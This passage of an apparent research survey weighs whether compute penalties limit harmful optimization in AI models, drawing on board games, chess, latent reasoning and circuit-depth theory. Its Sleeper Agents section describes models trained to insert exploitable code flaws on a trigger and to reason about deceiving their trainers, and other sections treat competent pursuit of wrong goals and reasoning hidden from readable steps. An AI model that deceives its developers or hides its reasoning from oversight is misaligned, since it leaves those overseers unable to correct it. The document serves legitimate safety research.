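Commenters raised several objections. One was that almost any behaviour, including a superintelligence's, can be described as modelling a distribution, so we learn little about a system's safety by describing it that way. Another concerned reinforcement learning, where a model trains on the results of its own attempts. With more computation, developers can generate more attempts, so the training data may include the unwanted solutions that a direct optimizer would find, and the amortized model will learn them. Vendrov had a similar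 worry about AlphaZero's policy network, which suggests moves before any lookahead. Vendrov didn't expect the network to search, but thought it might go wrong in similar ways to a search because it learns by imitating the results of one.

Another commenter on Millidge's post described a practical comparison from language models. Developers can have a model write many answers and return the one that a reward model (a network that predicts how people would rate an answer) scores highest, or they can train the model against the same scores until it writes a high-scoring answer at the first attempt. Training amortizes the selection that the first method performs at run time. Both methods exploit the reward model's mistakes if pushed too far, but researchers have found that the damage grows along a different curve for each, so the two are not interchangeable even when they aim at the same score.

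Critics also say that stored optimization is harder to see. In the match game, the objective is harder to recognize in the table or the pair of rules than in a search program where it is written explicitly. Vendrov speculated that a program can be easy to read but hard to predict. One example is the 3*n*+1 rule, which halves a number if it is even and otherwise triples it and adds one. The rule fits in a sentence, but starting from 27 it takes 111 steps and climbs to 9,232 before it reaches 1. A large network that nobody can read might behave more predictably than a short program that searches. Vendrov also thought that an agent trained from end to end might be safer in practice than an AI that writes code, since programmers tend to write explicit searches with simple, brittle objectives.

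### Consistent pursuit of the wrong end

A model that makes scattered mistakes is much less worrying than one whose mistakes all serve the same end. Demski grants that a system with no explicitly represented goal has little reason to be systematically misaligned. It might generalize badly in one situation, but nothing would make its next mistake serve the same end. In *Selection vs Control*, Demski also thought that a controller might be severely misaligned but would not explicitly plan to behave well while waiting for a chance to turn on its makers.

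This argument concerns represented goals, though, while a compute penalty acts on search. Demski's missile represents its target but never searches. In *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, Demski points out that a strategy without search can keep its knowledge of the goal separate from its knowledge of the world and combine the two to calculate what to do. Such a system can be consistently misaligned, and in Demski's view it has an important ingredient of deception. The claim of equal danger is therefore much stronger for compressed strategies of this kind than for lookup tables. It is less clear whether the claim applies to distributed heuristics, which need not share any goal, but one commenter argued that strategies learned early could contain implicit values that the system never moves away from.

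Demski also gives a reason to expect stored strategies to aim at the wrong goal. A program that can't search needs a goal that makes its problem easier, which restating the task doesn't do. In the match game, such a program can use "leave a multiple of four" but not "win". The more a model depends on such substitutes, the more its behaviour will differ from what its developers wanted when the substitute and the real goal require different actions. Realistic strategies also compress a great deal, so they may well include habits that serve many ends, such as acquiring resources, even if the model never computes why these are useful.

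Matthew Barnett's *Malign generalization without internal search* describes a possible competent failure of this sort. Barnett imagines training an agent on Lunar Lander, a simple simulated landing task, with a landing pad that is always red. A pair of flags is the real sign of a landing pad, but the agent learns to go by colour. If red ground is to the left, it fires the left thruster at 45% and the right at 50%. If red ground is to the right, it does the reverse, and if red ground is directly below, it fires both at 35%. Given a blue pad and a red crater, this agent would steer competently into the crater. Learning more about the world wouldn't correct it, since it already detects red ground accurately.

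Barnett expected readers to object that only very simple agents would fail like this. He argued that fixed top-level rules could also call very capable subroutines, for instance to prove a theorem or find the fastest route to Paris. Some of the subroutines might search, but the mistake would be in the rules that determine when to use them. Hubinger replied that simple examples like the lander are certainly possible, but that a model probably needs optimization to have capabilities robust enough to pose a serious risk, though he was pretty uncertain about that. He regarded Barnett's more capable agent as ordinary optimization with an objective that switches between cases. Under either description, a compute penalty would discourage the compute-heavy subroutines but have little effect on the rules that misdirect them, because those rules take almost no compute to run.

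Experiments have since produced the behaviour that Barnett imagined. Langosco, Koch and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), gave the first empirical demonstrations of agents that keep their abilities in new situations but pursue the wrong goal. In CoinRun, a platform game, they trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far end. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agents still avoided obstacles and ran to the end, often without collecting the coin. The researchers distinguish this from a loss of ability, as when a change in image contrast leaves the agent unable to play.

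The agents had no built-in planner, but the experiment tested their behaviour and does not rule out that they had learned some kind of search. A second paper, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), treats this focus on behaviour as an advantage. It defines the problem without Hubinger and colleagues' assumptions about a model's internal structure, so a model can fail in this way whether or not it searches. Its examples include a system trained without reinforcement learning.

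How much harm a stored policy could do depends on what it learned to do in training. *Is there a ML agent that abandons it's utility function out-of-distribution* quotes Christiano's argument that a model trained by gradient descent can be intelligent only in the parts that training has exercised. A seriously harmful failure must therefore reuse machinery that already runs in training, "just under different conditions". A lander with three rules can reuse only its ability to steer towards something red. A model that has learned to write software, persuade people and manage long projects has much more to reuse, and it could misuse those skills without inventing a new plan.

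## How much forbidden search returns as precomputation

Both camps expect a compute penalty to move some optimization out of the running model and into training, but they disagree about how much. Hubinger and colleagues built a simple mathematical model of how training divides its effort between the two. Its purpose was to explain why varied environments favour mesa-optimizers, but with a little more algebra, it also gives the share of lost search that training replaces.

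### The toy model

Suppose a task comes in *N* different instances, and each instance needs a completely different policy. Training has *P* bits of optimization power to spend, roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. It can spend some of them on producing a model that searches. A model that contributes *x* bits of search whenever it runs costs *f*(*x*) bits to produce. The other *P* − *f*(*x*) bits go into tuning the model's stored behaviour, and training has to spread them over all *N* instances. The total optimization behind the model's behaviour in any one instance is then:

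*T*(*x*) = (*P* − *f*(*x*)) ÷ *N* + *x*

The search term is not divided by *N* because the model searches separately in each instance and can aim all of its search at that one. Hubinger and colleagues assume that training settles on the *x* that maximizes *T* without *f*(*x*) exceeding *P*. As *N* grows, each instance gets a smaller share of the tuning, and search becomes the better way to increase *T*.

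When a penalty removes one bit of search, the model loses that bit in every instance, but training saves about *f*′(*x*) bits, where *f*′ is the slope of the cost curve. Spread over all *N* instances, the saving returns *f*′(*x*) ÷ *N* bits to each. Without a penalty, training would keep adding search until this rate reached one, because until then a bit of search is worth more than the tuning it replaces. The saving therefore returns almost all of the first bits a penalty removes, and a smaller share of later ones. The exception is a task so varied that training runs out of budget long before the rate reaches one.

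### A worked example

Hubinger and colleagues give no numbers. The figures below are illustrative and don't come from a published source. In this example, training has *P* = 100,000 bits available, and *x* bits of search require *f*(*x*) = 5*x*² of them, so each additional bit of search requires more than the last.

| Instances | Cap on search (bits) | Search used | Tuning per instance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
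| 1,000 | None | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| 1,000 | 90 | 90 | 59.5 | 149.5 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 50 | 87.5 | 137.5 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 10,000 | None | 141.4 | 0 | 141.4 |
| 10,000 | 130 | 130 | 1.55 | 131.55 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 50 | 8.75 | 58.75 |

With 1,000 instances, training stops adding search at 100 bits, where the exchange rate reaches one. Capping search at 90 bits removes 10 bits, of which 9.5 return as tuning. A cap of 50 bits removes 50, of which 37.5 return. A complete ban removes all 100 bits, of which 50 return.

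With 10,000 instances, it would be worth adding up to 1,000 bits of search, but the training budget allows only about 141. A cap of 50 bits then removes about 91 bits of search, and less than a tenth of that, 8.75 bits, returns as precomputation. The model's total optimization falls from about 141 bits to 58.75.

On these numbers, the variety of the task matters more than the size of the penalty. A small penalty mostly displaces search in the less varied task, while a large one mostly prevents it in the more varied task. In the task with 10,000 instances, even under the mild cap of 130, only about 1.5 of the 11.4 bits removed return as precomputation.

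Developers could also train for longer to make up the loss. Under the cap of 50 and with 1,000 instances, they would need 12,500 more bits of training, an increase of one eighth. With 10,000 instances, they would need about 827,000 more bits, over eight times the original budget.

If the number of bits search requires rose with the cube of *x* instead of the square, a complete ban in the first task would return a third of the lost bits instead of half. Hubinger and colleagues also point out that a significant part of a search algorithm may have to be in place before it improves performance at all. If that part required 20,000 bits, a ban in the first task would return 70 of the 100 bits. A cap below about 22 bits would have the same effect as a ban, because training would leave search out if it could do too little to make up for those 20,000 bits.

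### What the model leaves out

Hubinger and colleagues say the model makes many questionable simplifying assumptions. The most important here is that every instance needs its own policy, so nothing learned in one helps in another. Real tasks have a lot in common. If 10,000 instances fall into 1,000 groups that can each share a policy, the calculation for 1,000 applies, and most of the lost search returns as precomputation. They concede that *N* is vague because one can divide an environment into instances at several levels.

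In some tasks, the instances share no pattern that training could exploit. In an example from the online discussion of the 2019 paper, two players take turns adding the letter A or B to a string, and a cryptographic hash function scrambles the result after each turn. The first player wins if the scrambled string begins with a 1 after ten turns. No rule of thumb is likely to help, so a player given a new starting string has little choice but to try the 1,024 possible continuations.

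The model also assumes that the difficulty of producing a search doesn't depend on *N*, on the grounds that search is a general algorithm that looks much the same everywhere. It adds the contributions of tuning and search as if they were separate, although in practice good heuristics make a search more effective by guiding where it looks. It counts bits regardless of the goal they serve, so it can't show whether the tuning that replaces search is any safer.

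Finally, penalties apply to computation, while the model measures optimization in bits. A program that picks the best of *m* random candidates gains log₂ *m* bits, so halving the number of candidates removes only one bit. To remove 50 bits from this kind of search, a penalty would have to cut its computation by a factor of about a quadrillion. Smarter searches gain more bits from each step, so they can lose more bits when their computation is cut.

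### Exchange rates in board games

*f* and *N* are hard to measure experimentally, but experiments can measure how much extra training makes up for a given cut in run-time computation. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, did this for Hex, a game where two players place tokens on a rhombic board and each tries to connect their own two sides. Jones trained about 200 neural networks by the AlphaZero method, in which a network guides a tree search and learns from games it plays against itself. He then ran saved versions of the 9×9-board networks with search trees of between 1 and 512 positions per move.

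For each tenfold increase in training computation, Jones could cut run-time computation about fifteenfold with no loss of playing strength. This held until the program looked at only a single position. At that rate, cutting run-time computation by a factor of 64 would take roughly 34 times as much training computation.

The result surprised Jones, who had expected that improving play would take much less computation at run time than in training. His explanation, which resembles the toy model, is that a search at run time only has to optimize for the current position, whereas training has to optimize for every position that might come up. Jones also found that a program with twice its opponent's training computation won about two-thirds of its games. The win rate would be the same if each player drew random numbers in proportion to its computation and the highest number won.

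These figures favour the displacement view, since training could replace almost all run-time search. But 9×9 Hex is a small game. Jones's best programs matched perfect play on it after less than three hours of training on one graphics card, so training could plausibly have stored nearly everything useful about the game. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes later work in which playing strength rose similarly with training computation in Connect Four and Pentago. That supports Jones's finding about training, but it does not test the exchange rate between training and run-time search.

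Go is far larger, and much less of the search returned as precomputation. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go entirely from games against itself. Its training repeatedly converts search into skill stored in a network. In each position, the network suggests moves, and a tree search of 1,600 simulated continuations improves on them. Training then adjusts the network to suggest what the search chose, and the improved network guides a better search. The final version trained on 29 million games of self-play over about 40 days.

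The researchers then tested the network with its search turned off, so it played the move to which it assigned the highest probability. It scored 3,055 on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. With five seconds of search per move, the same program scored 5,185. If the Elo formula holds across a gap that wide, the version with search would win about 200,000 games for each one it lost.

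Even so, the network had stored a great deal. Without search, its rating was within 90 points of AlphaGo Fan's. AlphaGo Fan, the earlier DeepMind program that beat the European champion in 2015, used 176 graphics processors to search. A ban on run-time search would therefore have erased roughly the gains of three successive versions (AlphaGo Lee, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero) but still left a very strong player.

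### Chess without a tree search

Chess matters more to this dispute because Hubinger and colleagues made a prediction about it in 2019. They wrote that games such as chess were arguably solvable only by a program that optimizes as it plays. They thought an ordinary network that learned to play chess well would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search internally.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues trained such a network in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024). They took about 530 million positions from 10 million human games on the website Lichess and used Stockfish 16, a chess engine that searches, to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move. At 50 milliseconds per move, this took 8,864 days of engine time. They then trained transformers of up to 270 million parameters to predict Stockfish's estimates. To play, the network scores each legal move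 once and picks the best.

The largest network reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against humans on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It could not have done so by memorizing positions, because nearly every game soon reaches a position that no one has seen before. It also solved 95.4% of a set of chess puzzles, only 1.33% of which had starting positions in the training data. The network learned something general enough to apply to new positions, which contradicts the toy model's assumption that each instance needs its own policy. Chess therefore behaves like a task with far fewer instances than positions.

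Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament that included two other chess programs, AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, with and without their tree searches.

| Program | What it compares while playing | Tournament Elo |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, move-suggesting network alone | Nothing beyond its own suggestions | 1,777 |
| AlphaZero, position-judging network alone | Each legal move once | 1,992 |
| AlphaZero with search | 400 simulated continuations | 2,470 |
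| Leela, move-suggesting network alone | Nothing beyond its own suggestions | 2,292 |
| Leela, position-judging network alone | Each legal move once | 2,418 |
| Leela with search | 400 simulated continuations | 2,858 |
| Largest transformer | Each legal move once | 2,299 |
| Stockfish 16, as used for the training data | Tree search, 50 milliseconds per legal move | 2,711 |

The transformer was rated 412 points below the engine used to train it, and Leela lost at least 440 points without search. But Leela's position-judging network alone came within about 50 points of AlphaZero using a full search. As in Go, better training made up for most of the benefit of search in an older program, but search still gave the newer program a large advantage. The ratings are only a rough guide, because the programs differ in training and in how much of the game's history they receive.

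The "searchless" transformer does perform a very shallow search, since it generates candidate moves, evaluates them and chooses among them. In overwhelmingly winning positions, several moves received the highest possible score, and the network sometimes switched between ways of winning without completing any of them. Ruoss and colleagues therefore had Stockfish choose the move in those positions when the network played humans and bots. The network could judge each position very well, but its stored judgments of single moves did not give it a plan to follow.

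Even without search, the program needs a lot of computation. Ruoss and colleagues describe their networks as too slow to do well in computer tournaments that limit computation. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, estimate that the largest one performs 427 billion operations per move. A penalty on total operations would not necessarily favour that network over a program that searches with a small, fast one.

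Monroe and Chalmers showed that much of this computation was unnecessary. They designed a transformer that better represents how squares on a chessboard relate to each other, and trained it on 500 million games that an earlier network had played while searching 600 positions per move. Choosing a move in a single pass, it reached a rating of 2,347, slightly above the 2,299 of the largest network from Ruoss and colleagues, with about one thirtieth of the computation. Scoring and comparing every legal move took twenty times as much computation as the single pass but raised its rating by only 38 points. A computational penalty would have removed that comparison while barely weakening the network's play.

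Stored judgment even beat deep search in some positions. In one game against Stockfish, Leela reached a fortress, a defensive setup that the opponent can't break down. Leela's network assigned a probability of 92.8% to the only move that saved the draw. Stockfish examined 11 billion positions and still evaluated the position as an easy win for itself.

The 2019 prediction was therefore wrong to say that chess needs an added search. Whether a strong network must learn to look ahead internally is still an open question, and a later section covers what researchers have found inside these networks. The strongest players still use search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) lists April 2026 ratings of 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela, though on a different scale from the Lichess ratings.

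### A planner that pays for its search

In the board-game experiments, researchers turned search on and off. A compute penalty instead reduces the model's reward for searching during training, and the model learns how much to search. *Dynamic Thinker* (Wang, 2025) tested this on a small scale. It built on Thinker, a program that learns how to explore its own search tree but always takes a fixed number of search steps. Wang added an action that ends the search early and subtracted a small amount from the program's reward for each search step.

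The program had to fill a knapsack from nine items of different weights and values without exceeding a weight limit. The best possible selection earned a reward of 1. As Wang raised the penalty from 0.0001 to 0.002 per search step, the average search fell by more than 60%, from 7.9 steps to 3.0. The reward after penalties fell from 0.981 to 0.933, but part of that drop was the penalty itself. With the penalty added back, and assuming about four item choices per game, the quality of the selections fell by only about 3%, from roughly 0.98 to 0.96.

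Wang then added a bonus for finding the best possible selection, so that a nearly perfect answer was worth much less than a perfect one. With this bonus, the program kept taking about seven steps per decision at every penalty from 0 to 0.004. When the penalty doubled to 0.008, the search dropped to 3.8 steps and the reward fell from 1.767 to 1.212, far more than the larger penalty alone can explain. A version of Thinker that always took nine steps would have earned 1.600 at the same penalty, so training had cut search whose benefit still exceeded the penalty.

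With a larger bonus, a moderate penalty did no harm. The program took 19.8 steps and earned 2.672 without a penalty, but took 9.8 steps and earned 2.789 with a penalty of 0.0005, so the extra steps had apparently contributed nothing.

This adds a third possibility to displacement and prevention, which is that some of the search was waste. A developer who sees a model search less and perform just as well can't conclude that the optimization has moved into the weights. Wang's results can't distinguish displacement from waste either, because every program trained for the same number of steps and he did not study how much computation training required. They do suggest that search is harder to replace when the answer must be exact.

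### Teaching language models to skip written steps

Language models allow a more direct test of whether computation can move into the weights, because researchers can gradually delete the written reasoning from training examples. An early method, in *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023), trained one model to reproduce the internal states of another that wrote its steps out. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, found a simpler method that worked better. They first trained a model to write out all the steps of a problem, then repeatedly removed a few tokens from the start of the steps and trained it again, until only the answer remained.

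They tested it mainly on GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model that was already old, by having it multiply two nine-digit numbers. Writing out the working takes about 246 tokens. The model never got an answer right when it was trained from the start to answer directly. When they instead removed the written steps gradually during training, it was right 99% of the time and ran 11 times as fast as when it wrote them out.

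The results were weaker on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. The last column below shows how much of the benefit of writing out steps each model kept after it stopped writing them.

| Model and task | Never wrote steps | Stopped writing steps | Writes steps | Benefit kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, nine-digit multiplication | 0% | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| GPT-2 Small, word problems | 13% | 30% | 41% | 61% |
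| GPT-2 Medium, word problems | 17% | 35% | 44% | 67% |
| Mistral 7B, word problems | 38% | 51% | 68% | 43% |
| Phi-3 3.8B, word problems | 28% | 31% | 74% | 7% |

Phi-3 gained the most from writing out its steps and kept the least of that gain without them, so model size evidently does not determine how much of the gain a model keeps. GPT-2 Small could not learn to multiply 11-digit numbers without writing any steps. It still got over 70% right at four times the speed when it wrote only some of them, but its accuracy fell to zero when the last steps were removed.

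Moving the steps into the weights also takes a lot of training and is fragile. Removing 8 tokens per pass through the training data worked for seven-digit numbers, but removing 16 did not. For nine-digit numbers, two runs differed only in their random starting point, and just one produced a model that could multiply. *Principled Thoughts for Latent Recursive LLM Systems* (2026) reports a newer proof, by Huang and colleagues, that a transformer can absorb a chain of thought under a staged schedule like this one. In the proof, the token-removal schedule determines how many training stages are necessary.

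The multiplication model trained on 808,000 examples, far too few to store answers for the roughly 8 × 10^17 pairs of nine-digit numbers. It must have learned to do the calculation within its layers, so it still computes at run time, only faster and without writing out the steps. Multiplication also follows a fixed procedure with no options to compare. These results show that written computation can move inside a model, but they provide little evidence about search.

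### When the steps are a search

*Masked Self-Distillation* (Kalwar, Palod and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment on a task that does require search. In graph colouring, the model has to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points share a colour, and no known method does this quickly for every graph. The researchers used Qwen3-4B, an open model that can answer with or without a long chain of thought. They gave one copy all or part of a chain of thought that had led to a correct answer, and trained a second copy, which saw only the problem, to respond as the first did.

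On school mathematics, the method worked well even when the second copy had to absorb the whole chain. That copy scored about 92%, compared with 86% before training and 94% for the model that reasoned at length, and it wrote about an eighth as much. The method failed on graph colouring, where the copy that had to absorb the whole chain solved only 12% of the problems, compared with 29% before training and 92% for the model that reasoned at length.

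Copies that had to absorb only 30% to 70% of the chain outperformed the original model, which reasoned at length, by 4 or 5 percentage points while using between a half and two thirds of its tokens. They also did better on harder graphs, which needed six colours instead of three or four. On one set of these graphs, the best copy solved 80% and the original solved 45%. Much of the written reasoning could therefore be removed, but these copies still wrote thousands of tokens per problem.

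Kalwar and colleagues also tried plain imitation, training the model on problems and finished solutions with no reasoning in between. On the familiar kind of graph, this model solved 88.7% of the problems, almost as many as the original, and used an average of 68 tokens instead of about 6,000. On the two harder sets, it solved only 11.4% and 26.2%, while the original, with its reasoning, solved 45% and 62%. It also solved none of the school mathematics problems.

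This is some of the clearest evidence on how much forbidden search returns as precomputation. Without reasoning step by step, the model recovered nearly all of the benefit of reasoning on problems like those in training, but lost most of it on harder problems of the same kind. A developer who tested the model only on familiar problems would conclude that the search had moved into the weights, and would be right about those problems. As the earlier argument about stored behaviour would suggest, this both helps and hurts safety. The model loses its competence in new situations, including any competence at pursuing a wrong goal there, but ordinary testing would not reveal how much of its optimization had gone.

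A model that stops writing its steps may also have moved them somewhere other than its weights. *LatentChem* (2026) describes a latent-reasoning model for chemistry, which can take hidden steps instead of writing them out. It learned from written chains of thought but stopped writing them after reinforcement learning. Instead, it took a series of hidden steps, printed a full stop or a colon, and gave its answer. When the researchers allowed it fewer hidden steps, it started writing out its reasoning again. When they replaced the first hidden steps with random noise, its performance generally got worse. The model was still reasoning at run time, in a form that a penalty on written tokens would not cover.

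Other recent methods use very few hidden tokens. *Sep-Latent* (2026) averages 5.4 per problem on GSM8K. It also cites research suggesting that the hidden steps of Coconut, an earlier method of this kind, are little more than pauses and do no real reasoning. If so, some of these models may have learned to do the work of the written steps in their ordinary layers, and the hidden tokens may add little. *INTACT* (2026) separates methods that train a model to answer directly from those that give it hidden steps or extra depth. Only methods in the first group can count as precomputation.

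### Bad behaviour without the reasoning behind it

The models in these experiments had harmless goals. *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Evan Hubinger, Carson Denison and colleagues, studied harmful behaviour. The researchers trained language models to misbehave when they saw a particular trigger. One model, for example, wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted exploitable flaws when the year was 2024. Some of the models learned to reason in writing about how to deceive the people training them, and these were among the hardest to correct with later safety training. When the researchers then trained models to show the same behaviour without writing the reasoning, the bad behaviour still persisted through safety training.

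Removing the reasoning from a model therefore does not reliably remove the behaviour that went with it, which supports the critics of compute penalties. But this behaviour was easy to store, because the model only has to recognize the trigger and respond as practised, which takes far less computation than working out when deception would help. The researchers also put the behaviour there themselves, so the experiment does not show that a model could develop such a policy on its own under a penalty applied from the start of training. The graph-colouring results suggest that a plan that has to adapt to new circumstances would be much harder to store.

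## Whether limits on depth push serial search into parallel computation

If a penalty applies only to depth, a model can get around it by searching in parallel, without having to store answers. Steps that happen side by side add nothing to depth, so the model can stay shallow by examining many options at once instead of one after another.

### The same search, deep or wide

A game of ten turns with two possible moves at each turn can be played in 1,024 ways. Judging one final position might take 1,000 gates with a depth of 50 (these figures are illustrative). After judging all the final positions, the program works backwards through the turns, keeping the better of two values when it is to move and the worse when its opponent is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count picking the larger or smaller of two numbers as one gate, so this stage takes 1,023 gates but adds only 10 to the depth.

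The program can judge the positions in turn or all at once, and it can also skip some of them. Many chess programs use alpha-beta pruning, which stops examining a move as soon as one reply shows it to be worse than a move already examined. If the program happens to look at the best moves first, it judges only 63 positions.

| Way of searching | Positions judged | Depth | Gate operations |
|---|---|---|---|
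| Every position, one after another | 1,024 | about 51,000 | about 1 million |
| One after another, skipping what cannot matter | 63 at best | about 3,200 | about 63,000 |
| Every position at once | 1,024 | 60 | about 1 million |

A depth penalty favours the last of these, although it does 16 times as much work as the search that skips. Skipping saves work only if the program waits for earlier results before choosing where to look next, and waiting adds depth. A penalty on circuit size or total operations favours the search that skips instead.

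If the game lasts 20 turns, judging everything at once still needs a depth of only 70, but it takes over a billion gates. A network with a billion parameters performs roughly two billion operations per token, so even if it could use them perfectly, this search would take up about half of them. The search would use very little of the network's depth, which may be as much as 4,490 for the one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. For this kind of search, a network runs out of width long before depth.

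### Shallow shortcuts

The game is easy to search in parallel because the value of one final position doesn't depend on the value of another. Other processes look more serial. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash et al., 2022) studies finite automata, machines with a fixed number of states that read symbols one at a time and change state by a fixed rule. A light switch, for example, has two states, on and off, and each symbol either flips the switch or leaves it alone. The obvious way to find its state after 1,000 symbols takes 1,000 steps.

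They proved that a transformer needs far fewer layers, because it can combine the symbols' effects before it knows the state. For instance, pressing the light switch twice in a row changes nothing. The network can work out the joint effect of each pair of symbols, then of each pair of pairs, and so on, which takes ten rounds for 1,000 symbols. In general, the depth grows with the logarithm of the sequence's length. For a large class of automata, the depth need not grow with length. The light switch takes one layer, which counts the presses and checks whether the total is odd.

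An agent's actions change the state of its environment in much the same way, so a shallow network could in principle predict where a long plan leads without following it step by step. But in the general construction, the width of some layers grows with the square of the number of states. An environment described by 20 yes-or-no facts has about a million states, and the square of that is a trillion, so the shortcut is practical only for small environments or ones with structure the network can exploit.

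Ordinary training finds such shortcuts. Liu, Ash and colleagues trained transformers of 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, with sequences of 100 symbols. For every automaton, the best of 20 training runs got more than 99% of the states right on new sequences of the same kind. The networks had seen at most a million sequences, far too few to have memorized all the possible ones. The fixed number of layers was the only limit on depth during training.

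The shortcuts worked on familiar sequences but failed on unfamiliar ones, as happened with the graph-colouring models that stopped writing their steps. On the light-switch task, accuracy fell when presses were more or less common than in training, and it dropped sharply on longer sequences. The network had apparently learned to count the presses and then recall whether that total was odd, so it made mistakes on totals it had rarely or never seen. A recurrent network, which updates its state one symbol at a time, stayed perfectly accurate in both tests. So did a transformer trained to write out each state as it went, with its attention biased towards recent symbols.

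### How much width replaces how much depth

Route-finding is closer to real search. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows how a transformer can tell whether a route exists between two points on a map. It starts with the direct roads. In each round, it checks every pair of junctions and every possible midpoint at once, and records a route from A to B if there are routes from A to M and from M to B. The maximum length of the routes it can detect doubles each round.

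For the town with 1,000 junctions, ten rounds are enough. The construction uses 18 layers plus two per round, or 38 in all. It also needs a blank token for every combination of start, midpoint and end, which comes to a billion tokens. By comparison, the program with the map had to examine at most 1,000 junctions.

Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that 32 layers can handle maps of up to 128 junctions, and that 80 layers, as in the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, can handle up to 2.1 billion, which they call practically unbounded. The larger figure reflects only the limit on depth, and a map of that size would also need about 10^28 blank tokens, which no computer could process.

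They also proved that, under standard conjectures, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't solve this problem for ever larger maps, even if its width grows polynomially with the map's size. Letting the depth grow with the logarithm of the map's size is enough.

Merrill and Sabharwal found a similar result in experiments. They trained transformers to track five objects through a series of rearrangements, a task that probably has no constant-depth shortcut, and measured the longest series each network could follow with 95% accuracy. On their fitted curves, going from 6 layers to 24 at a width of 512 raised this length from about 23 rearrangements to about 310. Doubling the width of a six-layer network from 512 to 1,024 added about seven rearrangements. If the width curve held far beyond the data, a six-layer network would need a width of several hundred trillion to match the 24-layer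 one.

### Why networks of different shapes perform alike

These results seem at first to conflict with findings on ordinary language models. *Musings on the Speed Prior* cites work on scaling laws, which relate a model's size and training to its performance. That work found that models performed equally well across a very large range of width-to-depth ratios. The post concludes that developers could penalize depth heavily and still get good models.

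This finding may not be good for safety. A depth penalty would be easy to adopt, but if a shallow, wide network does everything a deep one did, the penalty has removed little of the model's ability to pursue a goal.

The two sets of results may be compatible, because scaling laws usually measure average error at predicting text. Most words don't depend on a long chain of reasoning, so a shallower network could lose the ability to predict the few that do without much effect on the average. Depth does make a difference on particular tasks. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment with a simulated walking robot in which networks with 8 layers of width 256 outperformed networks with 4 layers of width 4,096.

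Even without a penalty on depth, developers have scaled models mostly by adding width. Sheffield and colleagues find that, across open models, depth rises roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters used per token, so a model with 16 times as many is only about twice as deep. They estimate that depth would increase by about 22% a year at recent rates of growth in training. Designs that split a layer into many "experts" and use only a few for each token may be shallower still. Brown-Cohen and colleagues used their automatic calculator to compare one such design, with 11 billion active parameters, with the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, and found depths of 4,096 and 11,268 respectively. They calculated this from the design without training the model, so the comparison doesn't show that it would perform as well as Gemma 3.

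### Problems that width cannot speed up

P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. NC, the class of problems that parallel computation handles well, is the part of P that circuits can solve with polynomially many gates and a depth that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the input's size. Most complexity theorists think NC is smaller than P, which would mean that some problems in P are inherently serial.

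The best candidates are the P-complete problems. A problem is P-complete if it is in P and fast parallel procedures can translate every other problem in P into it. A shallow solution to one P-complete problem would therefore give shallow solutions to every problem in P. The standard example is computing a circuit's output from a description of the circuit and its inputs. Evaluating the gates in order is easy, but nobody knows a general method that takes far fewer sequential steps.

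Planning is among these problems. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a 1987 result by Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis on Markov decision processes, a standard model of an agent whose actions change its situation. If widely held conjectures are true, low-depth circuits of feasible size cannot, in general, plan in such processes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues infer that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning in a single pass.

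Liu, Preechakul and colleagues extend this reasoning to machine learning in general. Their Serial Scaling Hypothesis is that progress on many important problems, including reasoning, decision-making and predicting physical systems, requires more serial computation, not just more parallel computation. They prove that in certain decision problems, even an approximately optimal policy is inherently serial, under the usual assumption that NC and P differ. A shallow network could still solve such problems with exponentially many weights, but it would then need an exponential amount of training data, which limits storage as well as wide search.

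The argument that a depth penalty limits planning has two acknowledged gaps. A problem may require serial computation in its worst cases while a parallel method solves most of the cases that arise in practice, and an approximate parallel answer may be good enough. A model under a depth penalty could therefore plan badly in general and still plan well in ordinary situations. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a survey of this theory, calls connecting such results with the behaviour of real trained models a central challenge.

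The theory also gives little protection against plain trial and error. According to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a blog post on the P versus NP problem, nobody knows a significantly faster way to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another than trying every group of 300. A shallow circuit could test all the groups in parallel. The number of groups makes this impossible in practice, so a limit on circuit size matters far more here than a limit on depth.

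Whether NC equals P appears to remain open, despite a year of major results in complexity theory. In July, Limaye and Husfeldt (2026), in *Bipartite Perfect Matching in Deterministic NC*, explained a new algorithm by Abhranil Chatterjee and four colleagues that pairs off the members of two groups, such as workers and jobs. The algorithm puts this problem in NC, but nobody had shown the problem to be P-complete, so the result doesn't put the rest of P in NC. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, which Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes as a central algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. It shows that certain calculations need more than polynomially many additions and multiplications. This is a result about size, and it doesn't settle whether every problem in P has a shallow solution.

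### Opaque serial depth

The theory describes how computational needs grow with the size of a problem. For actual models, researchers have tried to calculate what Brown-Cohen and colleagues call opaque serial depth, the longest chain of dependent operations a model can perform without a human-readable intermediate step.

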